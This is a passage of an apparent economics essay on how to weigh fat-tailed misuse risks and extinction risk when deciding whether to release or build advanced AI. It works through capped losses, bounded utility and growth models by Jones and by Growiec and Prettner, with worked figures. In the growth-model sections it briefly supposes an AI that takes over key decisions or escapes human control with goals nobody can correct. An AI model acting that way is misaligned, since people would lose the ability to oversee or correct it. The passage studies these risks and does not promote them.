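The standard release rule depends on the difference between two expected misuse costs, which is undefined when both are infinite. Adding the access benefits doesn't help, because infinity plus or minus $20 billion is still infinity.

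A planner can sometimes compare two policies with infinite expected losses by working out the difference in harm attack by attack and then averaging. This requires knowing how the attacks under the two policies are related, which the two harm distributions do not show. Suppose that harm has the same infinite-mean distribution under release and under restriction. If exactly the same attacks happen either way, the difference is zero in every possible future, and so is its average. If the attacks under the two policies are unrelated, the difference is sometimes enormous in one direction and sometimes in the other, and its average does not exist. An analyst who simulated each policy separately would find that the sign of the average difference kept changing, however long the simulation ran.

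The earlier table of borrowed tails avoided this by assuming that the release adds separate attacks to those that would happen anyway, so the difference is the expected loss from the added attacks alone. That assumption is natural if the model creates new attackers, but less so if it changes the plans of existing ones.

Economists can also rank options with infinite totals using an overtaking criterion. For the release decision, the analyst picks a cap and counts any larger death toll as equal to the cap, which makes both options' expected losses finite. The analyst then compares the options at higher and higher caps. One option ranks above the other if its expected loss is lower at every cap beyond some point.

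The restriction that halves the chance of an attack also gives up $10 billion a year in access benefits. At low caps, full release does better. As the cap rises, the harm that the restriction prevents grows without limit while the lost benefits stay the same, so the restriction eventually does better. This happens once the cap passes about 38 billion deaths with the α of 0.62 for epidemics, or about 5 × 10^33 deaths with an α of 0.93. Both figures exceed the number of people alive, so in both cases the criterion favors the restriction only because of attacks that cannot happen.

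| Effect of restricted access (α = 0.93 under full release) | Comparison of expected values | Overtaking criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Raises α above 1 | Restriction wins | Restriction wins |
| Halves the number of added attacks | Undefined | Restriction wins |
| Changes nothing, because other models exist | Undefined, unless the identical attacks cancel | Full release wins |

Millner reaches a more extreme conclusion for the general problem, in a footnote that credits Karp with raising the issue. If the expected loss is infinite at every level of spending and there is a best policy under the overtaking criterion, that policy must be a = 1, which means giving up all of today's consumption. For any given cap there is an ordinary best level of spending, but it moves towards 1 as the cap rises. For AI models, any reduction in the number of attacks, however small, would outweigh any finite access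 benefit. The criterion would therefore require ending access altogether, and also closing university biology departments, since they train a few of the people who might carry out an attack.

This conclusion depends on further spending always having some effect on the tail. If restricting access has no effect, the misuse costs are the same at every cap, and the criterion favours full release. If restricting access prevents even one attack in a million, the criterion favours restriction, even if the benefits of access were a thousand times larger. To apply the criterion, a developer whose rivals offer similar models would have to know whether its own contribution to the risk is exactly zero or just very small.

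## What changes when damages or utility are bounded?

The overtaking comparison favored restriction only because of attacks that would kill more people than exist. A planner can exclude such attacks by capping the death toll at the world's population, about 8 billion. Every expected misuse cost is then finite, so the standard release rule always gives an answer. But that answer may depend heavily on where the planner puts the cap, and the same is true if the planner caps the utility function instead.

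### Capping deaths at the world's population

Suppose that the death toll of an added attack follows a power law from a minimum of m deaths up to a cap of K, and that no attack kills more than K people. For any α except 1, the average toll is

m × α/(1 − α) × [(K/m)^(1−α) − 1] / [1 − (m/K)^α]

At α = 1, the average toll is m × ln(K/m) / (1 − m/K). In the worked example, m is 1,000 and K is 8 billion, so the average toll is about 3,000 deaths at α = 1.5, 15,900 at α = 1 and 2.8 million at α = 0.5. With an added chance of 0.1% a year and a loss of $10 million per death, the yearly cost is $10,000 times the average toll, or $30 million, $159 million and $28.3 billion. The access benefits of $20 billion far exceed the cost in the first two cases but fall short of it in the third.

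With the cap, the release also passes in two cases where it failed before. With the α of 0.93 for international terrorist attacks, the expected cost falls from infinity to $271 million a year. With Cirillo and Taleb's α of 0.62 for epidemic deaths, it falls to $6.8 billion. The release now fails only if α is below about 0.53, but Cirillo and Taleb's estimate has a one-standard-error range of 0.47 to 0.91. The expected cost is $40 billion at 0.47, where the release fails, and $320 million at 0.91.

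Most of this finite cost still comes from attacks larger than any seen so far. Half the expected harm comes from attacks that kill more than 2.8 million people at α = 1, or more than 2 billion at α = 0.5. In both cases, about 1 in 2,800 attacks is that large. Since the release adds a 0.1% yearly chance of an attack, it would lead to one that large about once in 2.8 million years.

### How far the answer depends on the cap

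The table shows the expected misuse cost per year for three caps.

| Cap on deaths per attack | α = 1.5 | α = 1 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $29 million | $69 million | $316 million |
| 100 million | $30 million | $115 million | $3.2 billion |
| 8 billion | $30 million | $159 million | $28.3 billion |

At α = 1.5 the cap has little effect on the expected cost. At α = 1, each tenfold increase in the cap adds about $23 million, which is small compared with the benefits. At α = 0.5 the cost grows with the square root of the cap, and the decision reverses at a cap of 4 billion deaths, so a planner would have to know whether the worst possible attack could kill more than half of humanity.

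The result also depends on how the planner applies the cap. The figures above assume that attacks larger than the cap are impossible and spread their probability over the smaller ones. In the overtaking comparison, each attack larger than the cap instead counted as equal to it. At α = 0.5 and a cap of 8 billion deaths, that method doubles the cost to about $57 billion, and the decision reverses at a cap of 1 billion deaths.

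A cap well below 1 million deaths is easy to defend for attacks with explosives. For an engineered epidemic, the only cap nobody would dispute is world population, which may be too high to settle a release decision.

Climate economists have had the same difficulty with caps on lost consumption. *Ethics of the scientist qua policy advisor* (Frank, 2017) describes a study by Dietz that allowed fat-tailed damage but excluded any loss above 99% of consumption. The average damage from one more tonne of carbon dioxide ranged from $224 to $445, depending on the emissions scenario, the discount rate and η. A US government group had estimated about $43 using the same climate model, though with a higher discount rate.

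A 99% cap on consumption losses implies a value for survival. If η is 1, the worst loss the cap allows is as bad as giving up 4.6 times a person's consumption, valued at today's marginal utility. If η is 2, the figure is 99 times, close to rough estimates of the value of a statistical life, and if η is 3, it is 5,000 times. Dietz used η values of 1 and 3 with the same cap, so his two sets of results assume very different judgements about how bad the worst case is.

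### Bounding utility

*Bliss, Catastrophe, and Rational Policy* (Arrow and Priebsch, 2014) traces the idea of capping an outcome's value, rather than its size, to a letter Gabriel Cramer wrote in 1728 about what is now called the St. Petersburg paradox. A player wins 1 ducat with probability 1/2, 2 ducats with probability 1/4, 4 ducats with probability 1/8, and so on. The expected prize is infinite, but Cramer thought no reasonable person would pay 20 ducats to play. One of his solutions was to value any prize above 2^24 ducats, about 17 million, as if it were 2^24 ducats, which makes the game worth 13 ducats. The prizes have a tail index of 1, and each doubling of the limit adds only half a ducat to the game's value, so the exact limit matters little.

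Arrow and Priebsch also give a logical reason for avoiding infinite values. Expected utility theory rests on axioms about consistent preferences. One axiom is, in effect, that if option A is better than option B, A remains better after adding a small enough chance of some disaster. If the disaster has an infinitely negative value, any chance of it makes A worse than B. Nordhaus's asteroid example has this form. An analyst using the theory must therefore either exclude fat-tailed gambles like these or use a bounded utility function. Arrow and Priebsch do the latter, proposing several functions with both an upper and a lower limit.

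The standard utility function, with constant relative risk aversion η, cannot be bounded both above and below. Utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero if η is 1 or more, and rises without limit as consumption grows if η is 1 or less. A function bounded on both sides therefore needs an η that is lower for poor people than for rich ones.

Bounding utility is not enough to make the dismal theorem's price finite, because that price depends on marginal utility. If relative risk aversion (η) is constant at 0.5, utility falls only to zero as consumption falls to zero, but marginal utility becomes infinite. Arrow and Priebsch prove that marginal utility becomes infinite at zero consumption whenever η is positive there. A planner who wants a finite price under every distribution must therefore assume that η falls to zero as consumption does. *Expected utility and catastrophic consumption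 risk* (2016) works out which utility functions keep both expected utility and expected marginal utility finite under heavy tails. The release rule needs only expected utility to be finite, because it compares the total expected utilities of two options.

*Relative risk aversion must be close to 1* suggests a different way to avoid infinite expected losses. It keeps constant relative risk aversion and restricts wealth to levels that could really occur, but finds that any η outside the range from 0.75 to 1.15 still implies choices that very few people would make. The η of 2 used in most of the calculations above is well outside this range. At η = 1.15 and a damage exponent γ of 2, Millner's condition for finite expected welfare, α > γ(η − 1), requires only that α exceed 0.3, which would make expected welfare finite for most of the tails in the historical records. But evidence about how individuals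 gamble with their own money is a weak guide to how a society should value its own collapse.

### When the thin tail looks worse

*Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck, 2010) compares fat and thin tails with a limit on marginal utility. In the model, T degrees of warming reduce consumption from 1 to 1/(1 + T), and η is 2, so the marginal utility of consumption is (1 + T)². Warming follows either a fat-tailed distribution with α = 4/3 or a thin-tailed exponential one, chosen so that both give about a 10% chance of more than 4.5°C. The fat tail gives a 4.1% chance of more than 10°C, against 0.7% for the thin one.

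Without a limit on marginal utility, its expected value is 13 for the thin tail and infinite for the fat one. Pindyck assumed that marginal utility stops rising at some temperature. The table gives the results for several such limits, calculated from Pindyck's formulas. A higher expected marginal utility justifies more spending on prevention.

| Warming at which marginal utility stops rising | Consumption left at that point | Fat tail | Thin tail |
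|---|---|---|---|
| 5°C | 17% | 7.9 | 10.4 |
| 10°C | 9% | 12.8 | 12.6 |
| 15°C | 6% | 17.0 | 13.0 |
| 100°C | 1% | 63 | 13.0 |
| Never | none | infinite | 13.0 |

For limits below about 10°C, the thin tail justifies more spending than the fat tail. The thin-tailed exponential distribution makes moderate warming more likely, with a 22% chance of exceeding 3°C against 16% for the fat-tailed distribution, and moderate warming matters most when the value assigned to the worst outcomes is limited. Pindyck concludes that whether the tail is fat or thin gives little guidance by itself once social welfare is bounded.

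This is true for limits near the range of ordinary experience, but the values in the fat-tail column keep rising as the limit increases. Pindyck also considers a larger loss at the limit, to reflect the loss of future generations. If marginal utility triples at the limit, the thin tail gives the higher value only for limits up to about 6°C. In the misuse example, the cap of 8 billion deaths is 8 million times the size of the smallest attack, so the release decision is much closer to the bottom of the table than to the top.

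Even if people would pay only a modest, finite amount to avoid a climate catastrophe, that amount also depends on the other catastrophes they face. Pindyck's list of these includes nuclear and biological terrorism and a "mega-virus" that spreads uncontrollably. If there were twelve such threats and people would pay 10% of output to avoid each one taken alone, the total would be 120% of output, so the amount they would actually pay for each must be lower. A developer who compares the benefits of access with what people would pay to prevent an epidemic if it were the only threat will overstate the cost of misuse if society faces many other threats of the same size. With only a few such threats, the developer could instead understate it, because other disasters would leave people poorer and so make a further loss more painful.

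### What a smooth limit implies about survival

Pindyck's marginal utility stops rising abruptly. Millner prefers a smooth function, which for η above 1 can take the form

U(C) = −(ν + C/η)^(1−η)

Here ν is a positive constant that keeps utility finite when consumption is zero. If ν were zero, the function would have constant relative risk aversion η. With ν positive, relative risk aversion is C/(ν + C/η), which approaches zero as consumption approaches zero. Arrow and Priebsch's proof requires this property.

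Weitzman objected that such limits only replace infinity with some enormous finite number. Millner tested this with η = 4 and a very fat-tailed distribution for the logarithm of consumption. The price of a sure unit of future consumption was about 100 million times higher at ν = 0.001 than at ν = 1. Above ν = 1 the price was moderate and changed little, so Millner suggests that values in this range might be a good choice.

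But such a choice has unwelcome consequences for ordinary risks. At ν = 1, relative risk aversion at today's consumption is 0.8 instead of 4. If zero consumption means death, the same function values a life at only about 1.6 times a person's consumption, whereas rough estimates put it near 100 times and the worked example implies 800. ν would have to be about 0.05 to match the rough estimates, or about 0.02 to match the worked example. The price rises more than tenfold between these two values of ν, so the calculation is still sensitive to ν in the range that evidence about the value of life supports.

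*Bounding the CRRA Utility Functions* (Suen 2009) instead constructs a bounded function that is identical to the standard one except where consumption is very small or very large. This keeps η at its usual value in everyday decisions, but the planner must still choose a value for the worst outcome. Observing everyday choices cannot determine that value, which Weitzman's floor D(λ) also expresses, through the value of survival.

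### May a planner ignore very small probabilities?

With a limited utility function, a rare enough event cannot change a decision. Chichilnisky (2000), in *An axiomatic approach to choice under uncertainty with catastrophic risks*, gives a short proof. Suppose that option A beats option B by δ in expected utility, and that no outcome has a utility larger than Q in absolute size. Take any set of events whose total probability is less than

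ε = δ / 6Q

Any change to what happens in those events moves each option's expected utility by less than 2Qε, which is δ/3. A's lead of δ therefore shrinks by less than two-thirds, so A still has the higher expected utility.

Millner thinks this makes the dismal theorem irrelevant to policy choice, because events with probabilities below the threshold don't affect the ranking of two policies, even when the worst outcome is extremely bad. That is correct, but the threshold shrinks as the limit on utility grows. In the worked example, suppose that release leads by about $20 billion before the planner considers the far tail. If Q is the $80 quadrillion loss from the death of everyone alive, the threshold ε is about 1 in 24 million a year. At α = 0.5, the added chance of an attack that kills more than 2 billion people is about 1 in 2.8 million a year. That is above the threshold, so the planner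 can't ignore such attacks, which make up half of the expected cost.

Chichilnisky sees the same result as a defect. A criterion that ignores catastrophes below some probability is, in her view, biased against projects that would prevent them. Buchholz and Schymura (2012), in *Expected utility theory and the tyranny of catastrophic risks*, object from the other side that expected utility with a plausible degree of risk aversion lets such risks dominate. Chichilnisky's solution is to require that a ranking respond both to rare events and to common ones. She proves that, together with a continuity condition, this leads to a rule of the form

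w × (expected utility) + (1 − w) × (a term for extreme events)

with w strictly between 0 and 1. Her example is an electricity company that maximises its expected output while also minimising the chance of a blackout. In the simplest mathematical version, the second term depends only on what happens in ever rarer states of the world, and its weight does not shrink as those states become less likely. A developer who followed this version would count the worst case of a release at full weight whether its chance was one in a thousand or one in a trillion. The axioms leave w open, so the developer would also have to choose how much the worst case matters.

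### From individual limits to a social limit

Society's utility may have no lower limit even if every person's does. In Millner's example, the social loss becomes infinite when consumption falls to 27% of today's level. This happens only if people differ enough in how much they fear low consumption. If the constant v in each person's utility function is 0.1, the variance of the fear parameter φ has to exceed about 0.43 times its mean. If φ has no upper limit, a planner who cared only about the worst-off person would count any fall below 90% of today's consumption as infinitely bad.

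Millner contrasts this with a theorem by Arrow and Lind, under which a government can nearly disregard a risk that it spreads over many taxpayers. The theorem assumes that people's risks are independent, but a climate catastrophe strikes everyone together. Among misuse risks, fraud against separate households is close to the case Arrow and Lind considered, while a worldwide epidemic is closer to Millner's.

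The worked example avoids these difficulties by counting every death equally, whether an attack kills one thousand people or one billion. Some people think a single disaster with a million victims is worse than a million separate deaths, an attitude called catastrophe aversion. The review *Catastrophe aversion* found more evidence against this attitude than for it in studies of how people judge social risks, and argues that it may conflict with concern for equity. Counting deaths equally is therefore a reasonable default. Capping losses far below the world's population is harder to defend. With a cap of 100 million deaths, an attack that killed a billion people would count as no worse than one that killed 100 million.

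### Counting the people who are left

Millner points out that, when a catastrophe can shrink the population, Weitzman's single representative consumer makes sense only if welfare means the average utility of the people alive, a view called average utilitarianism. On this view, if misuse caused an epidemic that killed half of humanity but left the survivors' consumption unchanged, welfare would stay the same and the deaths themselves would not count as a loss.

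Average utilitarianism also implies that adding a person whose life is not worth living can be an improvement, because it raises the average if everyone else is even worse off. Classical utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's utility, avoids both problems but leads to what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that for any population of people with very good lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living is better.

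Millner recommends critical-level utilitarianism, which the philosopher John Broome has defended. For N people with average utility Ū, welfare is

N × (Ū − u*)

where u* is the critical level, the utility at which adding a person leaves the world neither better nor worse. This avoids the repugnant conclusion, but it can rank a large population with modestly good lives below a single person with a slightly bad one. If u* is 10, a hundred people with a utility of 5 contribute −500, while one person with a utility of −1 contributes −11.

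This rule also reduces the weight of the worst outcomes, because few people remain to suffer them. If the population falls as C^κ when consumption C approaches zero, expected welfare stays finite as long as κ is greater than η − 1. At η = 2, the population would have to shrink faster than in proportion to consumption. Millner thinks this is very likely, because people cannot survive without food, but does not claim to have ruled out an infinite loss. Only a limit on utility guarantees finite expected welfare for every distribution.

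The critical level, u*, can change the release decision. Millner applies it to the people alive at each time, so the death of a person with average utility Ū counts as a loss of Ū − u* instead of Ū. In the capped example with α = 0.5, this reduces the misuse cost from $28.3 billion to less than the access benefits if u* is more than about 29% of Ū. A planner who applied the critical level to whole lives would not subtract u* for people who have already been born.

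The cap of 8 billion deaths also leaves out future people. Suppose the planner counts every attack above the cap as killing everyone, and values each lost future person at the same $10 million. With the α of 0.62 for epidemics, the release fails the cost-benefit test if humanity's end would prevent more than about 17 billion future lives, roughly twice the present population. The threshold is 16 trillion at α = 1 and about 45 quadrillion at α = 1.5.

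## What do growth models with bounded utility say about catastrophic AI risk?

The limits on utility in the previous section mostly concerned how bad an outcome can be. When relative risk aversion η is above 1, the standard utility function also limits how good an outcome can be, because utility levels off as consumption grows. Economists have used this property to ask how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for the faster growth that advanced AI might bring. In these models, extinction ends all future welfare, and the analyst supplies its probability.

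### How long to run a dangerous technology

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which a journal published in 2024, imagines a planner who decides how many years, T, to run a powerful AI system. Running it raises consumption per person from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), where g is the growth rate. Humanity survives with probability e^(−δT), where δ is the yearly risk of extinction. For simplicity, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once. The utility of death is zero, and the planner chooses T to maximise

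e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

One more year of use raises consumption by a share g and brings a chance δ of losing everything. The planner therefore continues as long as

δ × v(c) ≤ g, where v(c) = u(c) / (c × u′(c))

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and puts annual consumption per person at about $40,000, so v is about 6 today.

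The utility function is the standard one plus a constant ū, which makes living better than dying:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−η)/(1−η)

For η above 1, the second term is negative and shrinks towards zero as consumption grows, so utility stays below ū. The value of a year of life is ūc^(η−1) − 1/(η−1), which rises with consumption, and faster when η is higher. With log utility (η = 1), the value of a year of life is ū + ln c, which rises very slowly.

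If the AI raises growth to 10% a year and the extinction risk is 1% a year, the planner runs it until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

| η | Years of use | Consumption multiplied by | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

With log utility, the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of ending humanity. With relative risk aversion of η = 2, the value of life rises almost in proportion to consumption, so the planner stops using AI after less than five years.

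If the extinction risk is 2% a year, the planner never starts, whatever the value of η, because 2% times 6 is 12%, which is more than the 10% gain. The planner starts only if the yearly risk is below about 1.7%. Jones says the 1% and 2% figures are "completely made up", so with log utility, current evidence can't settle whether the planner should use AI for 40 years or not at all.

### Why infinite consumption is worth so little

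Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble. Without the AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. Adopting the AI raises growth, but first there is a one-time chance δ that everyone dies. The planner adopts it if

U(without AI) < (1 − δ) × U(with AI)

With today's consumption set at 1, total welfare divided by the current population is

U = ū/r − 1/[(η − 1)(r + (η − 1)g)]

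where r is the discount rate minus the birth rate plus the death rate, or 2% in the baseline. At η = 2, ū has to be 7 for a year of life to be worth six years of consumption today. U is then 325 without the AI and about 341.7 with 10% growth. The highest acceptable risk is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%.

If the AI made consumption infinite overnight, the second term would vanish and U would be 350. Unlimited wealth would raise welfare by less than 8%, so the planner would accept a risk of at most 7.1% to get it. The table also shows Jones's cut-offs for an AI that halves the death rate.

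| η | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

At η = 1 or below, utility has no upper limit, and the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. This reverses Nordhaus's asteroid problem, since an infinite gain now outweighs every finite loss. Jones finds the result unappealing and notes that economists usually assume an η above 1.

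Longer lives change the result because each added year is worth as much as the years people already have, while added consumption has diminishing returns. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. At η = 2, this raises ū/r from 350 to 467, an increase several times the gain from infinite consumption. The planner treats death from disease and death from AI alike, so a large cut in deaths from disease can offset a large increase in the risk of death from AI.

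A lower discount rate strengthens both effects. When Jones lowers it by 1.45 percentage points, the cut-off for infinite consumption at η = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1% without longer lives, since extinction would destroy a more valuable future. With longer lives, the cut-off rises from 30% to 91%, partly because the birth rate stays the same, so fewer deaths make the population grow permanently faster. Jones argues that this faster growth is not essential, since in a simpler example with a fixed number of births and no discounting, a planner would still accept a 50% risk of extinction to double everyone's lifespan.

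Both versions treat a certain loss of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction. Jones acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse, which would lower the cut-offs. The models also leave out the option of waiting until the technology is safer.

### Cases in which the planner would not build

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, a revision of a paper from 2025, consider AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. Extinction can follow in two ways in their model. The AI may have harmful goals from the start, or it may start with good goals that later go wrong and that nobody can correct. If p₁ is the chance that such AI arrives, p₂ that it takes over the main decisions, p₃ that its goals are harmful and p₄ that good goals cannot be corrected, the chance of extinction is

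p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Setting all four probabilities to one half gives 19%. Experts' published guesses range from about zero to almost 100%, so Growiec and Prettner calculate the largest risk that a planner would accept instead of choosing an estimate.

Growth is 1.75% a year without the AI and between 5% and 40% with it. The table shows the results for 30% growth and a 3% discount rate.

| η | Largest acceptable risk of immediate extinction | Earliest acceptable date of certain extinction |
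|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything below 100% | After 20 years |
| 1 | 45% | After 42 years |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | After 196 years |
| 2 | 0.001% | After 379 years |

Growiec and Prettner prefer η = 1.5, and one sentence in their paper misprints the corresponding risk as 0.0028%. At η = 2, a 0.003% chance of immediate extinction is enough for the planner to refuse to build the AI, however unlikely later failures are. At both values of η, the planner also refuses if the yearly extinction risk keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption, unless the link between them is almost zero.

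These cut-offs are far below Jones's, mainly because people in Growiec and Prettner's model start so close to the upper limit of utility that further growth would add almost nothing to it. The model measures consumption relative to the minimum that people need to survive, and its results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. With world consumption at $12,500 per person a year, the minimum would be 27 cents a year. At η = 2, a year of life is then worth about 47,000 years of consumption, against 6 in Jones's model.

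If today's consumption is instead set so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption, the same formulas give cut-offs of about 16% at η = 1.5 and 8% at η = 2. The conclusion that AI should not be built even when the risk is very small therefore depends at least as much on the value assigned to life as on bounded utility.

Growiec and Prettner also ask what people would pay to make the AI safe. For this they use log utility, because with a higher η the planner would either not build or give up almost all consumption. Giving up a share w of consumption every year lowers log utility by −ln(1 − w) in each year. Removing a 10% risk of immediate extinction is worth 10% of average yearly utility. At 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, that average is about 20.8, so

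−ln(1 − w) = 2.08, which gives w = 87.5%

Across the other growth and discount rates, w ranges from 69% to nearly 100%. This result is less sensitive to the starting point, as valuing a year of life at six years of consumption lowers w only from 87.5% to 80%.

These payments continue forever, but they come out of an economy growing at 30% a year. People who gave up 87.5% of their consumption would return to today's level in about seven years. The 87.5% figure therefore reflects how a very rich future society would value its safety, and it is a poor guide to the share of present income that governments should spend on AI safety. Growiec and Prettner nevertheless use it to argue that current spending is far too low.

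### How much to spend on reducing the risk

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates how much society should pay to make advanced AI safer, taking its development as given. It starts by valuing a statistical life at $10 million, which makes avoiding a 1% risk of death worth $100,000 per person, more than the yearly US GDP per person of $85,000. If the danger falls within the next two decades, that justifies spending roughly 5% of GDP a year.

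Jones compares this with COVID-19. The United States lost nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%, mostly because people cut back their economic activity. Societies have therefore accepted costs of this size, but, as Jones notes, the pandemic was short and there is little reason to think that 4% was the right amount. In an earlier model by Hall, Jones and Klenow, avoiding COVID-19 deaths was worth 28% of GDP, based on an early mortality estimate of 0.44%.

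Willingness to pay is only part of the answer, because the money also has to reduce the risk. If x is the share of GDP that society spends each year, Jones assumes that the extinction risk is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending could remove, and α measures how well the spending works. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1%, φ is one half, and the danger comes after ten years. Spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. With η = 2 and no weight on future generations, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

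Jones then drew 10 million random combinations of assumptions from uniform distributions. The initial risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the removable share from 0% to 100%, and the share of removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate from 0% to 99%. The value of a life ranged from $5 million to $15 million, and the time until the danger from 5 to 20 years. The table shows the best yearly spending in these runs and in two variants.

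| | Average best share of GDP | Runs with no spending | Runs with at least 1% of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weight on future generations | 8.1% | 33.1% | 65.1% |
| A future population as large as today's also counts | 18.4% | 15.0% | 84.2% |
| Initial risk between 0% and 10% | 20.7% | 12.8% | 86.5% |

In the runs with no spending, the risk is low and the measures against it are ineffective. The 8.1% is the average of the best choices for planners who each know exactly which assumptions apply to them, so it need not be the best choice for one planner who has to decide without knowing that.

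A more serious problem is that these shares appear too large. In the baseline, spending a full year's GDP lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person but costs $85,000. Even the first dollar, which has the largest effect in the model, buys only about 41 cents' worth of safety, so optimal spending under an ordinary cost-benefit test would be zero. The discrepancy seems to come from the model's units. The equations express the value of life in single years of consumption but treat ten years of spending as one year's sacrifice, which makes safety look ten times cheaper than it is. The simulations use the same equations, so their shares of GDP are probably too high as well.

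In Jones's calculation, counting a future population as large as today's triples the value of what extinction would destroy, so the first dollar buys about $1.22 worth of safety. On the baseline assumptions, spending is therefore justified only if future generations get some weight, although Jones presents it as justified without any.

More effective safety measures would also change the result. Spending 1% of GDP for one year costs $850 per person, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least 1 in 12,000. In slides from August 2025, Jones makes the more modest claim that spending a third of 1% of GDP, about $100 billion, is easy to justify. To be worthwhile, that spending would have to lower the risk by about 1 in 35,000, or 0.3% of a 1% risk. This is plausible for research that has so far received little money, but nobody has measured how much such research lowers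 the risk. According to its abstract, the later book version, a chapter in *The Economics of Transformative AI* (2025), keeps the claim that at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios.

### How an economist in government reads the models

*The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026) is a lecture on this research given in May 2026 by Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister. He accepts Jones's conclusion that large spending is justified even without counting future generations. He gives the baseline as above 8% of GDP, but that figure is the average of the simulations. He also points out that the result does not rely on Weitzman's dismal theorem, although both give great weight to unlikely catastrophes.

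Leigh illustrates Growiec and Prettner's result with a bridge that halves everyone's travel time but has a tiny chance of collapsing with everyone on it. He concedes that expected values are harder to use when nobody can specify the probabilities, but he would still use cost-benefit analysis because it makes people consider the size of the loss.

Leigh's own contribution is an argument about incentives in which the chance of extinction depends on the stocks of dangerous capabilities and defences. Companies profit from building capabilities, but much of the benefit of better defences goes to rivals, other countries and future generations, so markets supply too little defence. The argument applies directly to misuse and, unlike the growth models, suggests which kinds of spending are likely to be neglected.

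Leigh also discusses bioterrorism, citing a count of 33 attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019, which killed nine people in all. He infers from the repeated attempts that attackers have lacked capability more than motive, but so few attacks in 50 years could also mean that few people had a motive.

### What the models can show about misuse

Jones names "bad actors" who use AI to design a lethal virus as one source of the risk, and includes them in the same δ as AI systems that escape human control. Growiec and Prettner leave misuse out and say that the total risk is therefore higher than in their model. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that this work takes harm from an AI with the wrong goals for granted and ignores the AI's own incentives to help or harm people. This objection matters little for misuse, where the attackers intend the harm.

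For misuse, the larger problem is that these models count only extinction as a catastrophe, so they leave out an attack that kills a million people, or a billion. The loss from extinction is also finite, because bounded utility gives the whole future a finite value. With only one size of catastrophe and a finite loss from it, the expected loss cannot be infinite, so the models avoid the fat-tail problem by assumption.

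Jones assumes that a 10% chance of extinction is as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population, so an analyst could bring smaller attacks back in by treating δ as the expected share of people killed. But that share is an average over attacks of every size, and a fat tail makes estimates of it unreliable. Jones's simulations do not test this problem because they use a uniform distribution between 0% and 2%, which has no tail.

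The planner in these models also decides whether humanity uses advanced AI at all, or how much it should spend on safety in total, but a developer decides on one release while other companies' models remain available. In the worked example, the release brings access benefits of $20 billion a year, or 0.02% of world consumption. If these benefits were permanent and the extinction risk came only once, Jones's rule would allow a risk of up to 0.02% divided by 6, or 1 in 30,000. If the risk returned every year, the limit would be only 1 in 4 million a year, from the earlier calculation with Weitzman's floor.

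The choice of η moves Jones's cut-offs from 35% to 2%, but the limit of 1 in 30,000 for a single release is practically the same for η of 1, 2 or 3. A gain of 0.02% is far too small for diminishing returns to matter. The developer still needs an estimate of the extinction risk that the release adds, which the growth models take as given.

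## What if the probabilities themselves are unknown?

The growth models take the chance of a catastrophe as an input, and the worked example, which caps deaths at the world's population, takes a tail index, α. A planner who considers α values of 1.5, 1 and 0.5 equally likely averages their yearly costs of $30 million, $159 million and $28.3 billion to get $9.5 billion. That is less than half the access benefits of $20 billion, so the release passes the cost-benefit test.

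No data support the weights of one third. The planner uses them because they have no reason to prefer one value to another, and weights of 10%, 10% and 80% would reverse the decision. Economists use the term ambiguity for situations in which people know which outcomes are possible but not how likely they are. Decision theorists have proposed rules for these situations that do not rely on a single set of probabilities.

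### Ellsberg's urns

The economist Daniel Ellsberg described the standard example in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. A second urn holds 100 balls in an unknown mix of red and black. A player names a colour, draws a ball from one of the urns and wins $100 if the colour matches. Many people prefer to draw from the first urn, whichever colour they name.

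No probabilities can explain this pattern. Someone who would rather bet on red from the first urn must think the chance of red from the second is below one half. The same person would also rather bet on black from the first urn, so they must think the chance of black from the second is below one half too, but the two chances have to add up to 1.

This preference for known probabilities over unknown ones is called ambiguity aversion. It differs from risk aversion, which depends on the size of the prizes, because here every bet pays either $100 or nothing. Theorists disagree about whether ambiguity aversion is a mistake or a sensible response to ignorance. A release decision is like a draw from the second urn, except that the planner knows even less about the contents.

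### Planning for the worst distribution

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler turned the preference into a formal rule in 1989, maxmin expected utility. The planner lists a set Q of probability distributions that seem possible, and values each option f by its worst expected utility over that set:

V(f) = min over q in Q of E_q[U(f)]

The planner then picks the option with the highest V. If a player thinks the second urn could hold anything from 40 to 60 red balls, a bet on either colour from that urn has a worst-case chance of winning of 40%. A bet on the first urn has a 50% chance, so the player chooses the first urn, as people in Ellsberg's example do.

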